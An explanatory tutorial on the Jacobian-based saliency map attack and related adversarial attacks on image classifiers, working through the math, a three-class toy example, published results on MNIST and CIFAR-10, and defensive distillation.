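# Saliency-map and DeepFool attacks: finding the pixels and directions that change a classifier's decision

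## What the attacks measure and the terms they use

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an input, called a perturbation, that makes the classifier put the input in the wrong class. The input might be a photograph, a handwritten digit or a list of the properties of a computer file. The attack takes place after training, and the attacker alters only the input.

Two well-known attacks of this kind appeared in November 2015. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the few input features that most affect the decision. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the input and steps to the nearest point where the decision would change. The size of the perturbation each attack needs to fool the classifier is an estimate of how close the input lies to a different decision.

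### From features to a decision

A classifier takes an input described by n numbers, called features. For a greyscale image, the features are the pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, has 28 × 28 = 784 features. The classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

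A classifier with three features and three classes is small enough to work through by hand, and both attacks will use it later. Its features x1, x2 and x3 lie between 0 and 1, and the logits of its classes A, B and C are:

A = −x1 − 2x2 − x3 + 4

B = 2x1 + 2x2 − x3 − 0.5

C = −x1 − 2x2 + x3 + 2.4

At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the logits are 2, 1 and 1.4. The decision is A, with C as runner-up.

Most neural networks turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. In the example the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 4.06, so the softmax output is 0.52 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.29 for C. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same decision. Their derivatives differ because each probability depends on all the logits, and this matters for attacks that use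 derivatives.

The gradient of a score is the list of its derivatives, one per feature: how fast the score changes as that feature rises and the others stay put. Stacking the gradients of all the scores gives the Jacobian, a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. For the logits of the example it is:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 |
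| C | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The first column shows that raising x1 lowers A and C and raises B. The example is linear, so this table holds at every input. In a neural network the entries depend on the input, so an attacker who has changed the input has to recompute them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They call the Jacobian the "forward derivative" and distinguish it from the gradients used in ordinary training. Training differentiates a cost function with respect to the network's weights, whereas the attack differentiates the network's outputs with respect to the input.

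Computing a Jacobian directly requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights and gradients. JSMA needs the architecture and trained weights but not the training data. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) defend the assumption that an attacker has white-box access, arguing that someone who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and apply the results to the original model.

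The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. In the example, each piece of the boundary is flat because the difference between two linear scores is linear. The boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at a given point, is the gradient of that difference. Between A and B it is (3, 4, 0), the second row of the table minus the first. The zero means that x3 doesn't affect which of the two scores higher. A neural network's boundary can bend, so its normal can change direction along the boundary. The curvature is how quickly the normal turns.

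### Four sizes for one perturbation

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how one measures it. Four measures of size are common, and two changes to an MNIST image show how much their results can differ.

| Size | What it measures | One pixel goes from black to white | Every pixel shifts by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 1 | 784 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 3.07 |
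| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 1 | 0.11 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 1 | 0.004 |

The shift in the last column is one step of an 8-bit image, too little to see, but it is the largest perturbation possible by L0 because it changes every pixel. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure of size is best and point out that none matches human perception perfectly. Conventions for computing L0 also differ. They count a colour pixel as one change however many of its three channels change, while others count each channel separately, which can triple the L0 size of the same perturbation.

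### The minimum-norm problem

Write k(x) for the class the classifier assigns to input x, and r for the perturbation. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

minimise ‖r‖ₚ over r, subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x) and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖r‖ₚ is whichever of the four sizes the attacker chose, and the last condition keeps every feature within its legal range. The size of the smallest r that satisfies both conditions is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

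This problem is untargeted, since any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack specifies one wrong class t and replaces the first condition with k(x + r) = t. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, so reaching a given class takes at least as large a perturbation and often a larger one. Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for a randomly chosen class, the easiest class and the hardest class. A figure for the easiest class in one paper can't be compared directly with a figure for a random class in another.

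Papers also differ on what counts as changing the decision. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) requires the classifier's output to differ from its original output, whether or not the original was correct. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) requires the output to differ from the correct label. The two definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input. When it is already wrong, the second gives a distance of zero, so including such inputs lowers the average distance.

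A fixed-budget attack solves an easier problem. It searches for any wrong decision within a preset perturbation size ε, and either succeeds or fails on each input. The results are usually summarized as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input. The share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at that ε, so the same set of distances gives the robust accuracy at every ε.

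Scionis and colleagues show that the ranking of defended classifiers can depend heavily on the choice of ε. They ran AutoAttack, a standard package of fixed-budget attacks, at ten budgets on 20 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under L2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. But fixed-budget attacks remain hard to beat at the budget they were tuned for. At the standard L-infinity budgets, the team's own collection of minimum-norm attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 models held back for testing, with an average gap of 0.2 percentage points in AutoAttack's favour.

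### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.3 that changes the decision and keeps the features in range, the smallest such perturbation has size at most 0.3. It could be smaller, for example 0.2 in a direction the attack never tried. A failed attack establishes even less, because there may be a perturbation it didn't find. One cause of failure is gradient masking, a property of some models that makes their gradients useless to an attacker even though small harmful perturbations still exist.

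An exact method could settle whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given distance, but it usually takes too much computation. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently. This is a worst-case result, because the proof uses networks constructed to compute logical formulas, and trained image classifiers may well be easier to check. Practical attacks instead follow gradients, which describe the classifier only near the current point.

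Researchers have computed the true minimum perturbation for very small networks and compared it with what an attack finds. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, starting from ten images and targeting each of the nine wrong digits. They then used binary search to narrow down the minimum distance, checking each distance with a verifier, a program that either proves that no harmful perturbation exists within that distance or produces one. Under L-infinity, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases on the normally trained network. In those cases the true minimum was on average about 12% below what the attack had found, and in many individual cases it was 30% or 40% lower. The attack had initially moved away from the nearest harmful input and converged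 on a more distant one, and starting from random nearby points did not help much.

Running several attacks and keeping the closest result narrows the gap. Marro and Lombardi did this with seven attacks, including DeepFool, on more than 2,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and overestimated the true L-infinity distance by 2% to 5% on average. These networks were also small, with at most about 80,000 parameters, and the averages exclude the 12% to 16% of cases in which the exact solver could not get close to the optimum.

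For larger networks, the best available check is a lower bound, a proof that no harmful perturbation exists within some smaller distance. Such proofs rely on approximations that can make the bound very loose. In experiments on ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance a strong attack found. The networks were trained either in the usual way or by adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs with their correct labels. The true distance lies between the two values and, going by the exact results on small networks, is probably closer to the distance the attack found.

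Any error in an attack's result makes the classifier look more robust than it is, so comparisons between classifiers need care. If an attack finds an average distance of 0.5 on one model and 0.8 on another, the second model may be more robust, or the attack may have been weaker against it.

### The first attacks

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the targeted minimum-norm problem under L2 and found it too hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

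c · (size of r) + (classifier's loss at x + r for the target class)

The loss is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability. For a fixed weight c, a standard optimisation routine (L-BFGS) finds an r that keeps the sum low, and an outer search adjusts c to reach the target with as little change as possible. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, because any local minimum would also be a global minimum. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the answer is approximate.

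The perturbations were still tiny. On one small MNIST network, the average change that brought accuracy down to zero was 0.058 per pixel, measured as a root mean square. (Multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, gives an L2 size of about 1.6.) Random noise about sixteen times stronger left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right, so a perturbation's direction evidently matters far more than its size.

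Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, and introduced an attack that needs much less computation. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in a highly nonlinear function. If every feature in a linear score shifts by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the L-infinity size of the perturbation is only ε, but the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This effect tends to grow with the number of features. With 784 features and a shift of 0.01, the score moves by 7.84 times the average absolute weight.

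Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a neural network in one step. This fixed-budget attack computes the gradient of the training cost with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and adds ε times those signs to the input. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 99.9% on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. Because the attack takes little computation, it was also practical for adversarial training, which cut the deeper network's error under the same attack to 17.9%. That result gives an optimistic upper bound on the network's robustness, since, as Carlini and colleagues note, stronger attacks still succeed against classifiers trained only on weak ones.

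The two attacks of November 2015 returned to looking for small perturbations, but they measured size differently. Papernot and colleagues tried to minimize L0, the number of pixels changed. On a digit classifier, JSMA reached the chosen wrong class in 97.1% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mainly tried to minimize L2, which they reported as a fraction of the image's L2 length. On an MNIST network of similar design, DeepFool averaged 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the method of Szegedy and colleagues and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, and the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is a little unfair, because that method had to use a single ε large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of the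 images, so its perturbations were larger than necessary on the easier ones.

The JSMA and DeepFool results cannot be converted into each other. JSMA can change a pixel from black to white, which gives an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum. The L2 form of DeepFool changes almost every pixel a little, so its L0 size is also close to the maximum.

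## Ranking pixels with a Jacobian saliency map

An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible needs to know which ones most influence the classifier's decision. Saliency maps score each pixel by this influence, and researchers already used them to visualise how networks reach their decisions. Papernot and colleagues adapted them for attacks. Their adversarial saliency map scores each feature by how well changing it moves the classifier's output toward the attacker's target, and JSMA changes the features with the highest scores.

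### The procedure

The attacker first picks a target class t, a step θ and a distortion limit Υ. The step is the amount the attack adds to each feature it selects, and the limit is the largest share of the features it may change. The attack then runs as a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Use the Jacobian to score the features that are still in the search.
3. Add θ to the feature, or pair of features, with the highest score, keeping each value within its legal range.
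4. Remove any changed feature that has saturated, meaning that it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the classifier now outputs t, if the limit allows no further change, or if no features are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, so each selected pixel saturates to white in one step and leaves the search. This version changes two pixels per round, so the limit Υ allows at most 784 × Υ ÷ 2 rounds, rounded down. With Υ at 14.5%, the attack can run for 56 rounds and change 112 pixels.

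The published pseudocode has two gaps that matter when implementing the attack. The search starts with all 784 pixels, including any that are already white, and selecting one of those uses one of the round's two picks without changing the image. The pseudocode also has no exit for a round in which no pair gets a positive score. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) adds a check that ends the search in that case.

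### Computing the derivatives

The name "forward derivative" describes how Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian, working through the network from the input towards the output. For a feature xᵢ and a layer k, the rule is:

∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′ₖ(zₖ) × (Wₖ · ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

Here Hₖ stands for the outputs of layer k, Wₖ for its weights, zₖ for its weighted inputs and f′ₖ for the slope of its activation function. Repeating the rule layer by layer gives the effect of one feature on every class, which is one column of the Jacobian. Standard backpropagation computes the same matrix row by row, with one backward pass per class. A digit classifier's Jacobian has 784 columns but only ten rows, so backpropagation usually takes much less computation.

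Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, point out that the computation needed for a full Jacobian grows with the number of features times the number of classes, and that researchers have largely overlooked this. JSMA can avoid much of that computation because its saliency map uses only the target's row of the Jacobian and the sum of the other rows. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so two backward passes are enough for any number of classes, one from the target's logit and one from the sum of all the logits.

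Papernot and colleagues describe their approach as much more powerful than earlier attacks based on gradient descent, though the derivatives it uses contain no new information. Sheatsley and colleagues use the chain rule to show that the gradient of a loss function is a weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows. JSMA has no loss function and combines the rows by a different rule.

Papernot and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and one output to compute logical AND, rounding inputs and outputs to the nearest whole number. The inputs (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) both round to (1, 0), so the correct output for both is 0, but the network gives 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Its derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike in this region and is small when either input is near 0. An attacker can use this derivative to find where a small change in the input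 has a large effect on the output.

### The increasing and decreasing maps

The score of a feature depends on two derivatives. Write aᵢ for the derivative of the target's score with respect to feature i, and bᵢ for the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores:

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

An attacker who plans to raise features uses the increasing map:

S⁺ᵢ = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0; otherwise aᵢ × |bᵢ|

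If aᵢ is negative, increasing the feature lowers the target class's score. If bᵢ is positive, increasing it raises the other classes' combined score. Either condition makes the feature unsuitable, so its saliency score is zero.

The decreasing map reverses both conditions, because lowering a feature has the opposite effect on every score:

S⁻ᵢ = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0; otherwise |aᵢ| × bᵢ

Papernot and colleagues compute these derivatives from the logits because softmax makes the derivatives extreme. Logits have no fixed total, so raising the target's logit does not necessarily lower the others, and the map has to check both conditions. Sheatsley and colleagues later merged the two maps into one that gives a feature a nonzero score whenever a and b have opposite signs.

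Multiplying a by |b| favours features that both raise the target and lower the total of the other classes over features that do mostly one. A feature with a = 10 and b = −0.1 scores 1, while one with a = 1.5 and b = −1.5 scores 2.25. With ten classes, though, raising the first feature increases the target's lead over the average rival about six times as fast as raising the second. A feature that raises the target and leaves the total of the other classes unchanged scores zero, even though it may be an excellent choice.

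The sum in b can also hide what happens to the class that currently has the highest score. The attack has to raise the target's score above that class's score, but b counts a fall in that score the same as an equal fall in a much lower one.

### The three-class example

In the three-class classifier from the previous section, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has logits of 2 for A, 1 for B and 1.4 for C. With B as the target, the increasing map gives these scores:

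| Feature | a (effect on B) | b (effect on A plus C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| x2 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| x3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The best feature is x2. With θ = +1, it rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1, and the logits become 1 for A, 2 for B and 0.4 for C, so the classifier predicts B after one round. The perturbation has an L0 size of 1, the smallest possible, and an L2 size of 0.5. That is twice the change needed to make A and B tie, which happens when x2 reaches 0.75.

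The same classifier shows how the sum in b can mislead. Suppose the attacker wants class C and can only lower features. Lowering x1 raises A and C equally and reduces B, so a is −1, b is +1 and the decreasing map gives x1 a score of 1. No other feature scores above zero. After x1 falls to 0, the logits are 2.5 for A, 0 for B and 1.9 for C. C is still 0.6 behind A, and the attack has no feature left to choose. Raising x3 to 1 would have made C the winner in one step.

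### Why the attack searches for pairs

On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both sign conditions. They therefore scored pairs, so that one pixel could make up for a small flaw in the other. For pixels p and q, the increasing version adds up their derivatives before checking the signs:

α = aₚ + a_q

β = bₚ + b_q

The attack picks the pixel pair with the largest −α × β among those with α > 0 and β < 0. When the attack decreases pixel values instead of increasing them, it requires α < 0 and β > 0.

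The paper's example pairs a pixel that has a = 5 and b = 0.1 with one that has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each scores zero alone, because the first slightly raises the other classes as it strongly raises the target, and the second slightly lowers the target as it strongly lowers the other classes. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.55.

A 784-pixel MNIST image contains 306,936 pairs of pixels, and in each round the attack has to test every pair still in the search. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) highlights this computational burden, which becomes much more serious on large images. Pixels in groups of three could compensate for each other in more ways, but an MNIST image contains about 80 million such groups.

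Changing pixels in pairs can also change more pixels than necessary. In the three-class example, the pair x1 and x2 has α = 4 and β = −6, so it scores 24. The pair x2 and x3 scores 4, and x1 and x3 scores 2. The attack therefore raises both x1 and x2 to 1 and reaches class B, although changing either one alone would have been enough. The same can happen in the last round on an MNIST image, where the first pixel of the pair may already have changed the decision.

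### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first took one image of each digit and, with no limit on distortion, tried to get it classified as each of the other nine digits. The increasing and decreasing attacks both succeeded in all 90 cases. The increasing attack changed 4.06% of the pixels on average, ranging from 0.26% (two pixels) to 13.78% (108 pixels).

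They also ran the increasing attack on a completely black image, once for each class. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the white pixels it added formed a recognisable version of the target digit, so the features the saliency map picks out for those classes have something in common with the shapes people recognise. For the other digits, the network assigned the target class to a pattern that did not clearly resemble the digit.

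The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could only increase pixel values and could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, since a higher limit brought little further success. This experiment produced the 97.1% success rate and the average of about 32 changed pixels given earlier. The success rate was almost the same on all three sets. The average covers only successful attempts, and including failures raises it from 4.02% of the pixels to 4.44%. Each attempt took less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor.

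The average over successes leaves out the hardest cases, so it should be read alongside the success rate. An attack limited to ten pixels would have a very low average but a poor success rate. The decreasing attack shows a mild form of this problem. Across 9,000 attempts, it changed an average of 3.62% of the pixels when it succeeded, but it succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves less information in the image, making it harder for the network to extract what it needs for any class. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attack has few pixels to lower. The success rate also depends on the test conditions. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of changes and counted only the easiest wrong class for each image. On one of their MNIST networks, the logit version of the decreasing attack succeeded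 on 99.1% of images, compared with 100% for the increasing attack. The 64.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often lowering pixels can fool a classifier when the attacker has more freedom.

### Which digits are hard to attack

Some combinations of original and target digit took many more changes than others. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to move into another class, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is consistent with an attack that can only add white pixels, since a few added strokes can turn a 1 into another digit but will not make an 8 look more like a 1.

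Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that easy and hard combinations differed mostly in how many changes it took to leave the original class. After that, both took a similar number of further changes to reach the target. They connect this with the network's confidence, which was higher for some digits than for others.

To compare combinations, they defined the hardness of moving from source class s to target class t as:

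H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. In practice they ran the attack at nine distortion limits from 0.3% to 38.3%, with 9,000 attempts at each, and added up the area between neighbouring results:

H(s, t) ≈ Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) ÷ 2

Suppose half the attempts succeed at one limit with an average distortion of 2%, and all of them succeed at the next with an average of 4%. That interval adds 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, to the hardness.

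This measure makes very hard combinations look easier than they are when many attempts fail. If the success rate for a combination never rises above 60%, the sum stops there and the remaining 40% add nothing. The high maximum limit of 38.3% probably kept this effect small on MNIST. Reporting the highest success rate alongside the measure would help readers spot the problem elsewhere.

Calculating hardness requires running the attack thousands of times. Papernot and colleagues also wanted a quick prediction for a single image, and proposed the "adversarial distance":

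A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with S(x, t)ᵢ > 0) ÷ M

M is the number of features, and the scores come from the first round of the attack. A value near 1 means that very few features meet the sign conditions, so the target should be hard to reach. For MNIST they counted pairs of pixels instead of single ones. Averaged over 1,000 images, the predictions for different combinations of digits showed a pattern similar to the measured hardness. They also proposed taking the lowest value of A over many images and targets as a measure of the whole network's robustness:

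R(F) = min A(x, t)

In the three-class example, two of the three features have positive scores for target B, so A is 1/3. For target C, only x3 has a positive score, so A is 2/3. A correctly ranks B as easier to reach than C here, since an attacker who changes a single feature must move it by at least 0.25 to reach B and at least 0.3 to reach C.

But A is not a distance in the usual sense. It counts the features that could help but doesn't measure how much they help or how far behind the target is. The example classifier has the same Jacobian everywhere, so A for target B is 1/3 at every input, even at (0.5, 0.74, 0.5), where raising x2 by just over 0.01 is enough to reach B. Similar averages for groups of images don't establish that A can identify the vulnerable images within a group, and the minimum of A is not a safe substitute for attacking the network.

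### What the human study tested

A perturbation that turned a 3 into a convincing 8 would not reveal much about the classifier. Papernot and colleagues therefore asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They report 349 participants in total, but the groups they describe contain 74, 184 and 203 people, which adds up to 461, so some people may have been in more than one group.

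The 74 people who saw unaltered images recognised 97.4% of them as digits and named 95.3% correctly. The group of 184 saw 1,707 images with different numbers of whitened pixels. Below a distortion of 14.29%, they recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above it, the share they named correctly fell to 71%.

That threshold equals 112 of the 784 pixels, the most the attack could change under its 14.5% limit, so people could still read most images within that limit. But the 90% figure combines all the images below the threshold, and those with 100 changed pixels were probably harder to read than those with ten.

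The group of 203 judged 5,355 images that differed in the size of the step θ. They identified the digit correctly in 95% of them overall and in about 90% when θ was +1 or −1. When θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, they did essentially as well as on unaltered images. A smaller step would therefore make the digits easier to read, but Papernot and colleagues found that the attack then had to change more pixels.

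The study tested whether people could still read the digits but not whether they noticed the changes, so it can't support the claim by Papernot and colleagues that humans cannot perceive the perturbation. Dozens of white dots on a black background are easy to see. A computer can also detect them, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for the attacked images than for the originals. However, Papernot and colleagues saw no reason to assume that this test would work on other data.

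The 14.29% threshold is also hard to apply beyond MNIST. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, convert it to 146 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, although the participants had seen only digits. More generally, a pixel count alone probably does not capture how people judge a change. In the experiments in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), perturbations with very different numbers of changed pixels could each be scaled until people just noticed them.

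### Retraining on the attacked images

Papernot and colleagues also tried to strengthen the network by training it on attacked images. They added 18,000 of these to the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set, trained a new copy of the network and made 9,000 new attempts against it. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. Applied to the main experiment's results, these changes would mean a success rate of about 90% and an average of about 43 changed pixels instead of 32.

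They called this result preliminary, and the improvement is modest. The attack still succeeded against the retrained network in about nine out of ten attempts. The result is probably optimistic because, as in the earlier experiment with the fast gradient sign method, the test used the same attack that had produced the extra training images.

### What a greedy search can miss

Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a best-first search without backtracking. It makes the change that looks best at the current input and, with θ = +1, never revisits it. The search is therefore short, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest successful set of pixels, or any successful set.

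For a linear classifier with two classes, a greedy search can find the smallest set of features. The attacker calculates how much each feature would contribute if moved to its limit, then changes the features with the largest contributions first. Even in this linear case, JSMA ranks features differently, because it multiplies two derivatives instead of calculating the gain in the target's lead, and it ignores how far a feature can still move. A pixel at 0.9 gets the same score as a black pixel with the same derivatives, although increasing it to its limit has only a tenth of the effect.

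In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel also depends on the others. Suppose the target class needs to gain 9 points on the leading class. Whitening pixel p gains 6. Whitening q or r gains 5 each while p is black, but only 1 each once p is white. Whitening just q and r would therefore gain 10, which is enough. But a search that ranks pairs by predicted gain picks p and q, with a predicted gain of 11 and an actual gain of 7. Adding r brings the total to 8, still one point short. Turning p black again would raise it to 10, but the search cannot undo a change.

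A whole-pixel change is also large enough to make the derivatives unreliable. Suppose the target's lead initially rises at a rate of 1 as a pixel brightens, but the rate falls steadily by 3 over the full range from black to white. The derivative predicts a gain of 1, but the average rate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the lead shrinks by 0.5. In general, if the rate can change by at most λ per unit of brightness, the prediction for a full change of a greyscale pixel can be wrong by up to λ/2. JSMA uses the new output only to check whether the attack has succeeded, and keeps the change even if it reduced the target's lead.

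*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures this error on bigger classifiers. It takes inputs that a search has already partly altered and compares the predicted and actual effects of each possible new pixel change on the decision. On nine defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the size of the predicted effect was almost useless for estimating the actual one. An attack that kept every proposed change, as JSMA does, had a failure rate 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points higher than the same attack with a check on the actual result. These figures come from a different attack and larger images, and the derivatives may well be more reliable on a small MNIST network.

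The same measurements suggest that backtracking would be worthwhile. On four defended ImageNet classifiers, the derivatives were much better at ranking which changed pixels the attack could safely undo than at ranking new pixels to change. The rank correlations were 0.63 to 0.65 for undoing changes and 0.06 to 0.12 for choosing new pixels.

After JSMA succeeds, an attacker can improve the result by restoring the changed pixels one at a time and keeping each restoration that leaves the image classified as the target. This takes about 32 extra evaluations for an average successful attack on MNIST, and it would undo the unnecessary change to x1 in the three-class example. Ruan and colleagues include a similar step in their method, which changed fewer pixels on average than JSMA in a comparison on MNIST.

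Restoring pixels can only shrink the set the attack found, and a smaller set may use entirely different pixels. Checking every possibility is impractical even for a small image, since there are more than 10²² ways to choose ten pixels from 784. Ruan and colleagues state that finding the true minimum is NP-hard, but their argument only counts how much computation an exhaustive search would take. The average of 32 pixels over JSMA's successes is therefore only an upper bound on the average minimum for those images.

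## Choosing the output layer, target and step size in a saliency attack

Before the search starts, an attacker running JSMA must choose whether to take derivatives of the logits or of the softmax output, which class to target, whether to raise or lower features, and how far to move each one. The choice of output layer can matter most, because on some networks it determines whether the attack works.

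### Logits or softmax output

Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so when a feature changes, the gains and losses of the classes cancel out. Writing F for the probabilities, and a and b for the two derivatives in the saliency map as before:

Σⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0, and therefore bᵢ = −aᵢ

The map's two sign conditions become one, because b is negative exactly when a is positive. The increasing map reduces to the square of a single derivative:

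S⁺ᵢ = aᵢ² if aᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

A pair of pixels scores (aₚ + a_q)², so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest a. The attack can find them by sorting 784 numbers instead of searching over pairs.

On logits, a and b need not cancel, so b contains information that a does not. How useful this information is becomes clearer when the softmax derivative is written in terms of the logits Z:

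∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ × (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ Fⱼ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

The bracket compares the change in the target's logit with the average change over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A class with almost no probability therefore hardly affects the result, whereas the logit map gives every other class the same weight. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target by 10 and the least likely class by 15. The logit map scores this pixel zero, even though the least likely class has no real chance of being predicted.

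Papernot and colleagues report better results with logits but give no figures for the comparison. The formula also casts some doubt on their argument that softmax makes the derivatives too extreme. A very small Fₜ shrinks the derivatives of all pixels by the same factor, so their order stays the same until the computer rounds them to zero.

In later tests on MNIST, the attack needed fewer changes with softmax than with logits. Wiyatno and Xu compared the two versions on networks without an effective defence, counting only the easiest wrong class for each image. The increasing attack changed an average of 17.9 pixels with softmax and 52.0 with logits. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15.5 and 42.2. Carlini and Wagner aimed at random wrong classes and also found softmax better on MNIST, with 45 changes against 56. But on CIFAR-10, softmax needed 110 changes and logits 58. Neither paper explains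 the disagreement, so it is safest to run both versions and keep the smaller perturbation for each image.

Accounts also differ on who introduced the logit version. Wiyatno and Xu credit it to Carlini and Wagner, while the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) says that the original attack used logits and that Carlini and Wagner switched to softmax. Papernot and colleagues state in the original JSMA paper that their implementation uses the last layer before the probabilities, so the logit version was theirs. The confusion probably arose because their equations use the symbol for the network's final output. Papernot's group also introduced the softmax version, which they used to test a defence, as Carlini and Wagner confirmed with them.

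The version names can be confusing too. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. Wiyatno and Xu use a plus or minus sign to show whether the attack raises or lowers features, so their "JSMA-F" is the softmax attack that lowers them.

### Defensive distillation

The defence in question was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a softmax with an extra constant T, called the temperature:

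Fᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

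In Papernot and colleagues' tests, defensive distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation could reduce the derivatives by a factor of 10³⁰, which they interpreted as a sign that the network was smoother and less sensitive to small changes. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also protected against the fast gradient sign method.

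Large logits are a simpler explanation for the smaller derivatives. During training, softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns logits about T times larger. Setting the temperature to 1 afterwards removes the division but leaves the logits large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the sum of the logits' absolute values on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100.

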